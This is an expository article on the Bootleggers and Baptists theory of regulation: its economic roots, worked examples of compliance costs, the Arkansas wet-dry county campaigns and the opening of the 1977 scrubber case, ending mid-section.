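# Bootleggers and Baptists: Coalitions of Moral Advocates and Firms Behind Safety Regulation

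## The theory and the economics behind it

Bootleggers and Baptists is a theory about why some regulations pass and stay in force. The American economist Bruce Yandle (1983) proposed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that such rules tend to draw support both from people who want them on moral grounds and from people who expect to make money from them. The name comes from laws in the American South that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptist churches campaigned for those laws because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because their legal competitors had to close.

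In this theory, a Baptist is anyone who argues for a rule on moral or public-interest grounds, and a bootlegger is anyone who supports the rule expecting to profit from it. Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists cause economic losses* points out that a Baptist need not be religious and a bootlegger need not break any law. The terms describe roles in a coalition, and people in either role may be entirely sincere. *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (Boudreaux and Meiners, 2020) puts the number of scholarly references to the theory at more than 5,000, and since 2023 the theory has become a familiar argument in disputes over safety rules for artificial intelligence.

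### Yandle's puzzle

Yandle came to economics after 15 years in the industrial machinery business. By the mid-1970s he was a professor collecting examples of government rules that seemed to him absurdly expensive. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when one target for the whole plant would have controlled pollution just as well for much less money. He and his colleagues concluded that regulators needed lessons in supply and demand.

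In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the staff of the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a presidential body, where he reviewed rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Trade Commission and other federal agencies. Many of the regulators turned out to know quite a bit of economics already. He was more puzzled that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules and sometimes feared that the economists would get rid of some.

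Yandle went back to his university unable to explain this. In 1983, by then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, he published an explanation. He now supposed that regulators were trying to keep their own costs down, whereas he had previously assumed that they were trying to keep society's costs down and kept making mistakes. Their own costs were of three kinds: the cost of a wrong decision, the cost of enforcement, and the trouble a legislator can make when a rule hurts a factory back home. A simple rule that treats everyone alike keeps the first two low, whatever it costs the economy. Industry and labour wanted protection from competition, new technology and losses. Yandle argued that a carefully built regulation can provide that protection while the public sees only its public purpose. He thought such efforts succeed best where people share a large worry, like the problem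 of alcohol, and the "solution" happens to move money from one group to another.

Sixteen years later, Yandle (1999) put the claim more sharply in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, writing that durable social regulation evolves when both groups demand it. Social regulation covers things like health, safety and the environment, while the older kind of regulation fixed prices and routes in a single industry. In his account, the Baptists supply the public case, while the bootleggers stay out of sight, pay some of the political costs, and attend to the details of the regulation's wording. A bootlegger will back a ban on Sunday sales but never a ban on Sunday drinking, though a Baptist might want both. The bootlegger can also leave much of the policing to the Baptists, who have their own reasons to complain when a bar opens on a Sunday.

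### What Stigler and Peltzman had already explained

Before Yandle wrote in 1983, economists already knew that industries sometimes profit from regulation. An older view, the public-interest theory, held that governments regulate to correct market failures. The competing idea was regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a law comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Stigler (1971) gave the idea of capture its economic basis in *The theory of economic regulation*. Readers have associated the phrase "regulatory capture" with him ever since, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it in that article.

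Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, and designs and operates it mainly for its own benefit. He asked why an industry with that much political power would seek regulation instead of money. At the time, American limits on oil imports cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, and he supposed that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry as much. His answer was that a cash subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it, while a limit on imports or entry keeps them out. The industry is seeking rent, which is profit above what it would earn under open competition, created in this case by a rule.

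Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to make it worth finding out. The industry has a great deal at stake, and gives political parties the votes and resources they need. Stigler looked for evidence of such bargains and found it in the truck weight limits of the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

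Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned the argument into algebra, and the industry came out of it with less than everything. His regulator wants the largest possible majority M, where

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who benefit from the rule, f is the net probability that a beneficiary supports it, and h is the net probability that a loser opposes it. Support rises with the benefit per person. Opposition rises with the "tax" on the losers, which may just be a higher price. It falls as more money is spent on persuading them. The regulator raises the tax until transferring one more dollar would add as much opposition as support.

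The regulator always stops short of the tax that would raise the most money, because close to that maximum a further increase brings in almost nothing to hand out and still makes enemies. So even an industry that collects all the benefits of regulation gets less than a well-run private cartel would have given it. Peltzman also showed that a regulator who can treat people within each camp differently will do it, so some producers may lose and some consumers may gain.

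Writing in ProMarket (2021) for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, Peltzman judged that its lasting insight was the importance of the industry's interest in how regulation works once it exists. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes him as saying that the affected industries resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s, but then usually played a prominent part in what the new agencies did. A company that fought a bill can therefore become one of the law's bootleggers after it passes.

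Yandle called his own contribution, which concerns what politicians tell voters, a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman. A legislator who does an industry a favour can't justify it by saying it will raise the industry's profits, and needs a moral argument instead. In an essay on the Kyoto climate treaty for the Hoover Digest, Yandle wrote that Baptists lower the cost of favour-seeking for the bootleggers, because a politician can then please both at once. He gave no equation for this, but the idea fits easily into Peltzman's. If people believe that a higher price leads to cleaner air, each extra cent provokes less opposition, and the regulator can move closer to the price the industry would have chosen. The same reasoning implies that neither group can succeed alone, because the moral advocates lack money and attention to detail, and the firms lack a reason they can give in public.

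### How a costly rule can make a firm richer

The theory requires that a rule that costs a firm money can still leave it better off, or there would be no bootleggers. This can happen when the rule burdens the firm's competitors more than the firm itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described it as a problem for antitrust law and compared it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs is the better strategy because the firm gives up no profit in the short run and its rivals need not close. Competitors with higher costs produce less, so the price can rise at once. Salop and Scheffman remarked that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals and cost the leading firm almost nothing.

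Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, worked out the consequences for government rules. A group of producers gains from tighter regulation if the market price rises by more than the group's own average cost. In total dollars, and ignoring the sales lost because people buy less at a higher price, a firm comes out ahead when

price rise × units sold > the firm's own compliance cost

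The price depends on the marginal producer, whose output is only just worth buying. A rule that is expensive for that producer and cheap for its competitors therefore raises the price by more than it raises the competitors' costs, which greatly increases their profits.

Suppose a safety rule costs each firm $10 million a year in testing and paperwork, whatever its size. That comes to $0.10 a unit for a firm that sells 100 million units a year and $2 a unit for one that sells 5 million. The large firm gains from the rule if the price rises by more than $0.10.

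Now suppose the small firm was only just covering its costs and the large firm is already producing all it can. Buyers still want the small firm's units, so the price rises by the $2 it takes to keep that firm in business. The large firm collects an extra $200 million, pays $10 million to comply, and is $190 million better off. The small firm collects an extra $10 million and spends it all on compliance. Buyers pay $210 million more, of which $20 million goes to the safety measures.

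(A fixed cost does not normally change a firm's price, because it does not change the cost of making one more unit. But a firm that is deciding whether to be in the market at all has to cover its average cost. For this reason Salop and colleagues count a potential entrant's average cost as a marginal one.)

The small firm may leave the market instead. The large firm's gain then depends on what happens to the missing 5 million units. If nobody replaces them and buyers cut back by about 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in price, the price rises by roughly $0.50 from its starting point of $10, and the large firm nets $40 million. If the large firm has spare capacity and takes over those sales at the old price, it may well end up worse off, because at a margin of $1 a unit the added sales bring in $5 million, half of what the rule costs. It could later raise the price by up to about $2 before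 a small firm could afford to come back.

An exemption for small firms changes the result again. If the small firm pays nothing and still sets the price, the price stays the same and the large firm loses $10 million. If the large firm can pass on its ten-cent cost, it breaks even and the small firm earns an extra $500,000, which makes the small firm the bootlegger. The size threshold above which a law applies can therefore determine which companies have a financial reason to want the law.

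| What happens to the small firm | Change in price | Large firm's profit | Small firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays, and sets the price | +$2.00 | +$190 million | no change |
| Leaves, and nobody replaces its output | about +$0.50 | about +$40 million | closes |
| Leaves, and the large firm takes its sales at a $1 margin | none | −$5 million | closes |
| Is exempt, and sets the price | none | −$10 million | no change |
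| Is exempt, and the large firm passes on its cost | +$0.10 | no change | +$0.5 million |

The $190 million gain depends heavily on the assumption that the large firm cannot expand. Salop and colleagues also give a formula for markets in which both groups of producers can adjust their output equally easily. The price then rises by no more than the average increase in marginal cost, weighted by market share. The small firm has just under 5 percent of the market, so its $2 adds about nine and a half cents to that average, and the large firm's fixed cost adds nothing. The large firm now makes a small loss, because the price rises by less than the ten cents per unit it spends on compliance. Fixed compliance costs do give big companies an advantage in cost per unit, but whether a big company profits from them depends on who sets the price.

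A firm that seems to be the victim of a rule may have little reason to lobby against it. A marginal producer that earned no rent before the rule may lose none afterwards, because the price rises by the amount of its extra cost. An entire industry can also gain. If a rule raises the cost of every firm's least profitable units, all the firms produce less and the price rises, much as if they had agreed to restrict output, which competition law would forbid.

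Salop and colleagues cautioned that a regulation may benefit consumers and create rents at the same time, and they saw little decisive evidence that rent-seeking alone explained environmental or food and drug rules. Their model can rule out rent-seeking as the explanation when a regulation could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in extra profit, but it cannot establish the motive when a regulation could do both.

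### Signs of a coalition

In his 1999 article, Yandle listed features of a law that hint at a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists behind it. One is a technology standard, which prescribes the method or equipment a firm must use. A performance standard instead sets a result and lets the firm choose the method. A company that already owns the prescribed equipment, and especially one that holds the patent on it, has a strong reason to prefer a technology standard, because a performance standard might let a competitor reach the same result at lower cost.

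Another sign is a stricter limit for new plants than for old ones, often with grandfathering, which exempts existing plants or products from the new requirement entirely. Every future competitor faces a cost that the incumbents never paid. In the example above, this would raise the entrant's average cost, the price could rise to match, and the existing plants would keep the difference. Yandle's best example was the 1977 requirement that new coal-fired power plants install scrubbers, whether or not they burned dirty coal.

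Yandle also could think of no firm that had ever campaigned for a tax on emissions. Such a tax would cut pollution at lower cost, but incumbents would have to pay it along with everyone else. Environmental groups had practical reasons to go along with detailed federal statutes. One national law is easier to lobby for than fifty state laws, and a technical violation is easier to prove in court than damage.

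Some coalitions leave none of these marks. In the early 1990s, protection of the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal timberland in the Pacific Northwest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, up 81 percent from a year earlier. It also employed wildlife biologists to search for owl habitat on land it did not own. The rule restricted output without prescribing equipment or exempting old plants. As the inequality above would suggest, Weyerhaeuser profited because the price rise applied to all the timber it still sold.

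A technology standard or a grandfather clause can also exist without a bootlegger behind it. In Yandle's 1983 account, regulators choose simple, uniform rules because they are easy to enforce and hard to get wrong. Technology standards often fit that description, since an inspector can see whether a plant has a scrubber. Grandfathering may also have an innocent explanation, because refitting an old plant can cost far more than building a new one to the same standard. Either kind of rule is a reason to look for a bootlegger, but confirming one requires finding a firm that gained from the rule and pressed for it.

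### Why bootleggers might pay Baptists

The original story requires no contact between the bootleggers and the Baptists. Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, built a mathematical model of whether a bootlegger should fund the Baptists' lobbying. In the model, the bootlegger's best subsidy is greater than zero unless a certain set of conditions holds.

A firm that spends only on its own lobbyists gets less from each additional dollar, because legislators discount arguments from anyone with an obvious stake. At some point, a dollar given to a sympathetic charity wins more votes than another dollar spent on lobbyists. By ordinary marginal reasoning, a sensible bootlegger splits its budget so that the last dollar spent on each has the same effect. It gives the charity nothing only if even the first dollar given would have less effect than the last dollar spent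 on its own lobbyists.

Shogren was mainly interested in how the subsidy affects the measurement of rent-seeking, because it creates what he called a moral smoke screen. If a firm spends $1 million on its own lobbyists and gives another $1 million to a public-interest group, someone adding up corporate lobbying will count only the first million and attribute the second to public spirit. Estimates of rent-seeking may therefore be far too low, and separating rent-seeking from public-spirited activity becomes extremely difficult.

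The theory is hard to test if, as the model predicts, the money is hidden, because failing to find any proves very little and someone convinced of the theory can keep suspecting every charity. Researchers can get around this by studying places where the law requires disclosure. *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* did this for county elections on alcohol in Arkansas and found coalitions of churches and liquor stores, with most of the money coming from the stores. A subsidy also does not show whether the recipients are sincere, since a firm that wants a convincing advocate will do best to fund people who already believe in the cause.

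### Four ways of working together

In 2014 Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, published a book, also called *Bootleggers and Baptists*, that distinguishes four ways the two groups can operate.

In the covert mode, the bootlegger borrows the Baptist's language, so there may be no separate Baptist. Sloboda (2017), in a review of *Bootleggers and Baptists*, gives the example of an industry that asks for import restrictions on the grounds that they protect consumers from shoddy foreign goods. Yandle found a purer example in 1998, when American corn growers were at risk of losing a federal subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn. They celebrated Earth Day that year by drawing attention to what ethanol could do about global warming, and the subsidy survived.

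Accounts of the non-cooperative mode differ. The John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015) describes it as the two groups pursuing the same goal separately, as in the original Sunday closing story. Sloboda describes a split within one of the groups, where one faction sides with the other group against the rest of its own. For instance, firms with a new technology may join campaigners in attacking the harms done by firms that still use the old one. The two descriptions are compatible but call for different evidence. An investigator would compare what each group wanted under the Locke Foundation's description, and look for conflict within an industry under Sloboda's.

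In the cooperative mode, the groups know each other and work together openly, or the bootleggers give the Baptists direct support, as in Shogren's model. Sloboda's review gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law backed by large retailers, large insurers, unions and health-care activists. In the coordinated mode, a politician assembles the coalition. Smith and Yandle's example is President Clinton, who brought together the housing industry and campaigners for home ownership to press for looser lending standards.

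The distinctions between the four modes matter because people often use "bootleggers and Baptists" as an accusation, and each mode supports a different one. Showing that a company and a charity want the same law establishes only the non-cooperative mode, as the Locke Foundation defines it. Establishing more than that requires evidence of payments or joint planning.

The same roles appear among the opponents of a rule. A company may profit from a law's absence or repeal, while other people oppose the law on principle, because they believe in liberty or open competition. Richard McKenzie, a former colleague of Yandle's who wrote the opening tribute in Boudreaux and Meiners's volume, complained of too many bootleggers and Baptists on both sides of the minimum wage debate.

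### Three claims that cases can test

The bootleggers and Baptists theory is easy to stretch after the fact, and a theory that fits every law is not much use. Yandle remarked that once someone has explained the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to appear everywhere. But three of its claims are specific enough to test.

The theory's boldest claim is that a coalition of both groups wins more often than either would alone. Smith and Yandle compared a moral appeal with no hidden financial beneficiaries to "a sailboat without a breeze". The Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* quotes that line to support a further claim, that if only one group acts, the bootleggers will probably do better. A fair test has to include bills that failed, because a study of only the laws that passed would find plenty of coalitions but couldn't show how often coalitions lose. Useful cases include bills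 that had moral support but no industry money, and bills that had both and still failed. The best are similar bills in neighbouring places with different supporters.

Another claim is that firms shape the details of regulation. The best evidence for this is in the clauses on which the partners' interests diverge, such as those on exemptions, thresholds, the treatment of existing products, and the choice between a technology standard and a performance standard. These clauses are especially informative where surviving drafts show what changed after a company objected. Both partners may want a ban on Sunday sales, so we can't tell from the ban itself who had more influence. Some industries first resist regulation and later steer it, as Peltzman pointed out, so the search for evidence has to continue after the law passes, in the agency that administers it.

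The last claim is that the resulting rules endure. Yandle reasoned in 1983 that people who have bargained hard for a regulation will defend it. Susan Dudley, who saw this from the inside when she ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, observed in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that companies which generally favour less regulation still join coalitions to resist particular acts of deregulation.

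Yandle thought such rules could be undone by new technology, shifts in population, unexpected changes in the cost of labour or materials, or new information about what a rule costs voters. Microwave and satellite links, for instance, weakened the demand for AT&T's protected telephone monopoly. The repeal of an old rule after its market has changed is therefore consistent with the theory, but the collapse of a rule that both coalition partners still wanted, when nothing else had changed, would be evidence against it.

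## Alcohol bans: Sunday closing laws and the dry counties of Arkansas

### Sunday closing laws

Sunday closing laws, or blue laws, restrict what businesses may do on the Christian Sabbath. According to MIT News, nearly every American state had one by the end of the nineteenth century, and a push to repeal them began in the 1960s. Some alcohol restrictions have survived. In October 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A spirited fight breaks out over local alcohol bans in Arkansas*, twelve states still banned retail sales of spirits on Sundays.

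The bootleggers in Yandle's story want the law to cut the legal supply of alcohol without reducing demand. A ban on Sunday sales suits them better than a ban on Sunday drinking, because people who obeyed a drinking ban wouldn't buy from bootleggers. But a sales ban is also easier to enforce, since police can see an open bar from the street but can't see people drinking at home. A legislature with no bootleggers to please might well have written the same law.

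It is hard to establish whether real bootleggers ever lobbied for such laws. The nearest equivalent is national Prohibition, and a Center for Growth and Opportunity chapter on alcohol regulation quotes Daniel Okrent, who wrote a history of it. Okrent called the Baptist and Methodist clergy and the criminals who profited from Prohibition implicit allies. He also admitted that it isn't easy to prove the criminals gave money to "dry" politicians, because evidence such as a campaign cheque signed by Al Capone is unlikely to turn up. The bootleggers of the original story are best read as an illustration of who stood to gain from the laws.

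Yandle later looked for the laws' actual supporters in a statistical study, *Labor markets and sunday closing laws* (Price and Yandle, 1987), of which states had Sunday closing laws of any kind, not only on alcohol, in 1970 and 1984. States with higher union membership were more likely to have a law, though this effect was declining. States where a larger share of women did paid work were less likely to have one, and this effect was growing. A natural reading is that unions wanted a guaranteed day off for shop workers, while women with weekday jobs needed Sunday to do the shopping. If so, shop workers were among those with a material interest in the laws.

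Studies disagree about whether Sunday bans did what their moral supporters hoped. Lovenheim and Steefel (2011), in *Do blue laws save lives?*, found little change in the rate of fatal accidents in states that had repealed their bans on Sunday alcohol sales, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity chapter. Yu and Kaffine, in *Blue Laws, DUIs and Alcohol-Related Accidents*, found no change in alcohol-related accidents or traffic citations after Colorado's repeal in July 2008, though earlier studies of New Mexico had found that such accidents rose by 30 percent or more on Sundays. Middleton and colleagues (2010) reviewed 14 studies and concluded that Sunday sales increase both drinking and crashes, according to a summary by Public Health Law Research.

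Lovenheim and Steefel's result on road deaths probably deserves more weight than much of the earlier work, because they could compare many repeals instead of only one. It doesn't settle whether people drink more after repeal. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman found in 2008 that repeal increased drinking and drug use among people who had been religious. They also found that it reduced church attendance and donations, so the churches had some money at stake too.

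The Center for Growth and Opportunity chapter treats the laws' lack of effect on accidents as a sign that bootleggers were behind them. This inference is weak because people who simply want a quiet Sunday can support a law that doesn't prevent accidents. Records of who paid for the campaigns would be better evidence, and Arkansas has such records.

### Liquor stores at the county line

Arkansas still restricts Sunday alcohol sales. In early December 2026, Little Rock's city board was backing a petition for a public vote on allowing them. *Little Rock Sunday Alcohol Sales* (Jones, 2026) estimates that the petition needs about 10,100 signatures. But Arkansas's best evidence for Yandle's theory comes from fights over whether a county allows alcohol sales at all. Each of the state's 75 counties can vote itself "wet" or "dry". A dry county bans the sale of alcohol, but its residents can buy it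 in a wet county and drink it at home.

The economist Jeremy Horpedahl studied these votes in *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*. The Baptists in his study are churches and religious organisations of several denominations. The bootleggers are owners of liquor stores in wet counties, who run legal businesses and would lose customers if a neighbouring dry county allowed alcohol sales. The Arkansas Code's *Financial reports* (2016) requires any committee that raises or spends more than $500 on such a campaign to file a report with the state's ethics commission. Horpedahl used newspapers and church newsletters to find out what churches contributed in other ways.

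Some liquor stores depend heavily on customers from dry areas. The owner of 67 Liquor in Possum Grape told the Los Angeles Times that legalisation would hurt her business, which drew customers from dry areas as far as 60 miles away. In a law review note, *A Spirited Revolution*, Harper (2016) cites another store that had drawn as much as 65 percent of its business from dry counties.

Harper also describes an exception to the ban that worked well for these stores. Since 1969 Arkansas has let "private clubs" serve drinks in dry counties, and a 2003 law widened the definition enough to admit ordinary restaurants. The clubs could not buy from wholesalers, as a restaurant in a wet county would, and had to get their supplies from retailers across the county line. One restaurateur was spending $250,000 a year that way. By 2013 the dry counties had about 260 club permits. The churches had a ban with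 a large hole in it, and the liquor stores were selling through the hole. (By 2015 legislators had taken steps to let the clubs buy from wholesalers.)

It is uncertain whether the bans improve public safety. A Baptist pastor in Newton County predicted that new alcohol sales would bring more drunk driving. The mayor of Harrison, in neighbouring Boone County, argued that legalisation had reduced it, because people no longer drove 30 miles for beer and opened one on the way back. Boone and Clark counties both voted to allow alcohol sales in 2010. According to Harper, arrests for driving while intoxicated fell from 173 in 2011 to 115 in 2013 in Boone County, and from 109 to 81 in Clark County. These figures are weak evidence because they start after the vote, include no county that stayed dry, and depend on how actively the police look for drunk drivers.

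### The 38 percent rule

Campaigners must collect signatures from 38 percent of a county's registered voters to hold a vote on alcohol. The requirement has changed several times, and a high one has made the existing law, wet or dry, harder to change. When Arkansas made all its counties wet in 1935, a vote to go dry required signatures from 35 percent of voters, and no county held one. In 1942 the state's voters lowered the requirement to 15 percent, and within two years 18 counties had gone dry.

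The legislature raised it to 30 percent in 1985 and to 38 percent in 1993. The sponsor of the 1993 law said that frequent alcohol elections were dividing communities. Harper traces the 1993 increase to a 1986 vote in Conway County, where a proposal to ban alcohol sales failed by 33 votes. A former head of the state's alcohol agency thought the threshold was meant to protect dry counties and county-line liquor stores. It does protect those stores, because a store's own county can't easily go dry and the county next door can't easily go wet.

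An ordinary county referendum in Arkansas requires far fewer signatures, 15 percent of the votes cast for a particular office at the last general election. Harper compares the two requirements using Saline County's 2012 figures. The county had 66,398 registered voters, and 39,178 of them voted in the race for circuit clerk, the office used in the calculation. An alcohol vote would have needed 25,231 signatures, compared with 5,877 for an ordinary referendum.

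At that turnout, 19,590 votes would have won the election, about 5,600 fewer than the number of signatures the petition needed. A petition needs more signatures than a majority needs votes whenever turnout is below 76 percent, because 38 percent of registered voters is then more than half of those who vote. Horpedahl reports in *Arkansas’ Alcohol Fight* that this was true of every election since 1993 for which he had data. Signers may stay home on election day, or may only want the question put to a vote. Even so, a successful petition shows that the county probably has a majority for legal sales, and opponents who wait for the election have very little chance of winning.

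The opponents' best chance is to keep the question off the ballot. They can try to talk people out of signing the petition, as some churches did. If the campaigners still collect enough signatures, the opponents can challenge the signatures in court, where Arkansas judges insist on strict compliance with the rules before an election.

The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Save Energy Reap Taxes v. Shaw* (2008) describes one such campaign in Sharp County that year. The campaigners needed 4,369 signatures and submitted 5,017, of which the county clerk accepted 4,620, or 251 more than required. Two opponents sued. With the help of a forensic document examiner, the judge found that some people had signed for others on 23 pages, and he struck out all 238 signatures on those pages. A single false signature voids the canvasser's sworn statement about the page, and the campaigners must then prove that every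 other signature on it is real, which they had not done.

Another 222 signatures were disqualified because a canvasser had signed most of her sworn statements before taking them to the notary, who was supposed to watch her sign. One more was disqualified because a husband had signed for his wife. That brought the total disqualified to 461 and left the petition 210 signatures short. The Supreme Court upheld the decision on 16 October, less than three weeks before the election.

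Small numbers of signatures decided other petitions too. The Arkansas Supreme Court took the Clark County question off the 2008 ballot by striking out 40 signatures. In 2016 the Independence County clerk refused to count 424 otherwise valid signatures because someone from outside the county had signed the same sheets, according to Justia's *Keep Our Dollars in Independence County v. Mitchell* (2017). A lawyer may be able to remove a whole page of good signatures by finding one bad one, but that takes time and expert witnesses that a group of rural churches may not be able to afford.

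### Who paid, and what happened

*Not-So-Unlikely Coalitions* (Horpedahl, 2021) traces campaign money county by county. In 2006, Marion County became the first to legalise sales under the 38 percent rule. A Baptist church organised the opposition a month before the election, when the question was already on the ballot. Its committee raised less than $2,000, spent most of it on signs and newspaper advertisements, and lost.

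In Sharp County two years later, opponents formed two committees. One raised a little over $18,000, about $17,000 of it from churches. The other raised just over $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and from distributors across the state line in Missouri. When it registered, it stated that its purpose was to keep the question off the ballot. Together the committees spent 94.5 percent of their money on legal fees. A member of the church group, unhappy that the court had combined the two lawsuits, told a newspaper that the group had never been willing to take money from alcohol interests.

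Sharp County's campaigners tried again in 2012, and the county went wet. This time no liquor-store committee opposed them. A church-funded group did, raising about $11,000 and spending more than three-quarters of it on advertising and nothing on lawyers.

| County and year | Raised by liquor sellers against legalisation | Raised by church groups against legalisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marion, 2006 | none identified | under $2,000 | legalised |
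| Sharp, 2008 | about $56,000 | about $18,000 | kept off the ballot |
| Sharp, 2012 | none | about $11,000 | legalised |
| Saline, 2014 | $157,500 | no figure given | legalised |

Saline County was the only county that went wet despite strong opposition from liquor stores. Supporters of legalisation raised more than $700,000, mostly from Walmart, which wanted to sell alcohol in its own shops. Both campaigns therefore had a bootlegger, a business that stood to profit if its side won.

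According to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Our Community, Our Dollars v. Bullock* (2014), a clerk stopped counting when the petition was 73 signatures over the required 25,580, with 960 still unchecked. Three voters sued, and a judge struck out 156 signatures, which left the petition 83 short. He refused to consider the unchecked signatures, although 720 of them turned out to belong to registered voters. The Supreme Court reversed his decision on 31 October, four days before the election.

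Elsewhere the liquor stores spent more than they had in Sharp County, and the petitions failed. The stores raised $119,900 in Craighead County and $280,000 in Faulkner County in 2014, and over $300,000 in Johnson County in 2016. In Craighead County the money went to committees with names like "Local Citizens for Safety and Prosperity". A local television station there interviewed the state director of the Arkansas Family Coalition, a religious group, to represent the opponents, and its reports did not mention the stores' donations. This is the division of labour Yandle described, and it did not require the stores and the religious group to coordinate.

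Open cooperation was rarer. In Jacksonville, a pastor who couldn't raise money from local churches turned to nearby liquor stores, and later said each side had been honest with the other.

### Counting the attempts

Horpedahl gives different totals in two accounts. In the 2020 summary of his research, he counted at least 21 countywide attempts to legalise sales since 1993. The ten that reached the ballot all passed. In the 2021 article, he wrote that 11 counties had legalised sales since Marion County's change in 2006, two of them in 2020.

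Ten successes plus two more in 2020 make twelve, which agrees with the figure of eleven if that figure leaves out Marion County; otherwise, one county is unaccounted for. Harper lists eight counties that had gone wet by the end of 2014, which fits a total of twelve if two more followed between then and early 2020.

The first count also implies eleven failures. Horpedahl's article names Sharp County in 2008 and eight petitions from 2014 and 2016, in Craighead, Crawford, Faulkner, Johnson, Randolph and Yell counties and twice in Independence County. Clark County in 2008 and Newton County in 2014 would make eleven. The match may be partly coincidence, since Ballotpedia's *Arkansas 2008 local ballot measures* includes another petition that fell short in 2008, and Horpedahl said "at least".

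Almost all the counties where petitions failed in 2014 and 2016 had an identifiable liquor-store group working against the petition. Of the 11 counties in the later count of successes, only Saline had a large opposing group of this kind.

### How much the coalition explains

Horpedahl concludes that churches often lose when they act alone and usually win when they have liquor-store money. His best evidence is the two votes in Sharp County, where the churches were the same and the obvious difference was the liquor stores' money. But the stores chose to stay out in 2012, for reasons Horpedahl calls a puzzle. Perhaps the second petition was better. After losing over a notary's signature, the campaigners would presumably have been careful about notaries the next time, and a store owner who saw a clean petition with plenty of signatures to spare would have had little reason to hire a lawyer. In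 that case, the stores stayed out because they expected to lose, and their absence didn't cause the churches' defeat.

This problem affects the whole comparison. The clerk announces how many signatures a petition has to spare before opponents must decide whether to sue. Liquor stores that fund lawsuits against petitions with few signatures to spare will often win, even if their money does little to change the outcome.

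Geography could help separate the two explanations. Horpedahl suggests that some coalitions never formed because the dry county was "landlocked" among other dry counties, with no liquor store close enough to have a stake in the outcome. In these counties, distance explains the stores' absence, whatever the quality of the petition. If petitions succeeded more often there than in counties with wet neighbours, that would be better evidence that the money matters. However, landlocked counties may well be more religious, which would make their petitions harder to win, and with only about two dozen attempts in all, a few unusual counties could determine the result.

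The 38 percent rule can also defeat a petition without organized opposition. In Faulkner County, campaigners collected an estimated 18,800 signatures in 2014 and needed about 25,700. The stores' $280,000 may have discouraged some people from signing, but the campaign fell almost 7,000 short and might have failed anyway. It collected three times as many signatures as the rule for ordinary referendums would have required.

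In Newton County, neither side formed a committee. A shopkeeper who wanted to sell beer and wine needed 2,200 signatures and fell just short, after ministers took out newspaper advertisements against the petition and one promised to post the signers' names at his church. Either the churches defeated the petition without help from liquor stores, or the signature requirement was enough to defeat it. The same pastor said he had posted names in Boone County in 2010, but the petition there succeeded.

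The Arkansas cases give decent support to the theory's claim that the churches can't succeed without the liquor stores, but very little to its claim that the stores need the churches. Horpedahl found religious opposition almost everywhere, so there is hardly any county that could show how the stores would have done alone. In Sharp County, the stores funded a lawsuit about signatures and notaries, which a judge could decide without considering any moral argument, so they might have won it without the churches.

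The churches' role should matter more when the public votes. In 2014 Arkansas voted on a constitutional amendment to legalise alcohol sales in all 75 counties, and the 38 percent rule did not apply. By September liquor stores, their owners and trade groups had given $1.2 million to the committee opposing the amendment, according to Park Street. The largest share, $400,000, came from dealers in Conway County, which borders the dry and populous Faulkner County. The committee's chairman called the stores and the religious objectors "strange bedfellows". One pastor said he had already worked with feminists against pornography and with Mississippi casinos against gambling in Arkansas.

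The committee tried to have the amendment removed from the ballot but lost in the Arkansas Supreme Court in *Richardson v. Martin* (2014). Voters then rejected the amendment. The coalition thus won at least one popular vote with a public case that relied heavily on local control, although most of the money in the county campaigns had come from outside the county. Some voters seem to have cared about whether the decision was made locally, since Saline and Columbia counties voted to go wet on the same day that the state rejected the amendment.

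## Scrubbers on new coal plants: the US Clean Air Act amendments of 1977

In the 1970s, coal producers in the eastern United States, like the liquor stores on Arkansas's county lines, wanted to keep their customers from switching to other suppliers. Electric utilities had begun to buy low-sulphur coal from the West because it helped them meet a new federal limit on air pollution. In 1977 the eastern producers and leading environmental groups persuaded Congress to change the law so that new coal-fired power plants needed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas, even if they burned low-sulphur coal.

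Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School made the episode famous with *Beyond the New Deal*, a 1980 article in the Yale Law Journal. They called the alliance the "clean air/dirty coal coalition", according to a summary in the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*. In the subtitle of their 1981 book, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, they described the result as a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers".

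### Two ways to meet the 1971 limit

Burning coal turns the sulphur in it into sulphur dioxide, which damages people's lungs and contributes to acid rain. Power plants produced 64 percent of US sulphur dioxide emissions in 1976, according to *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the scrubber rule.

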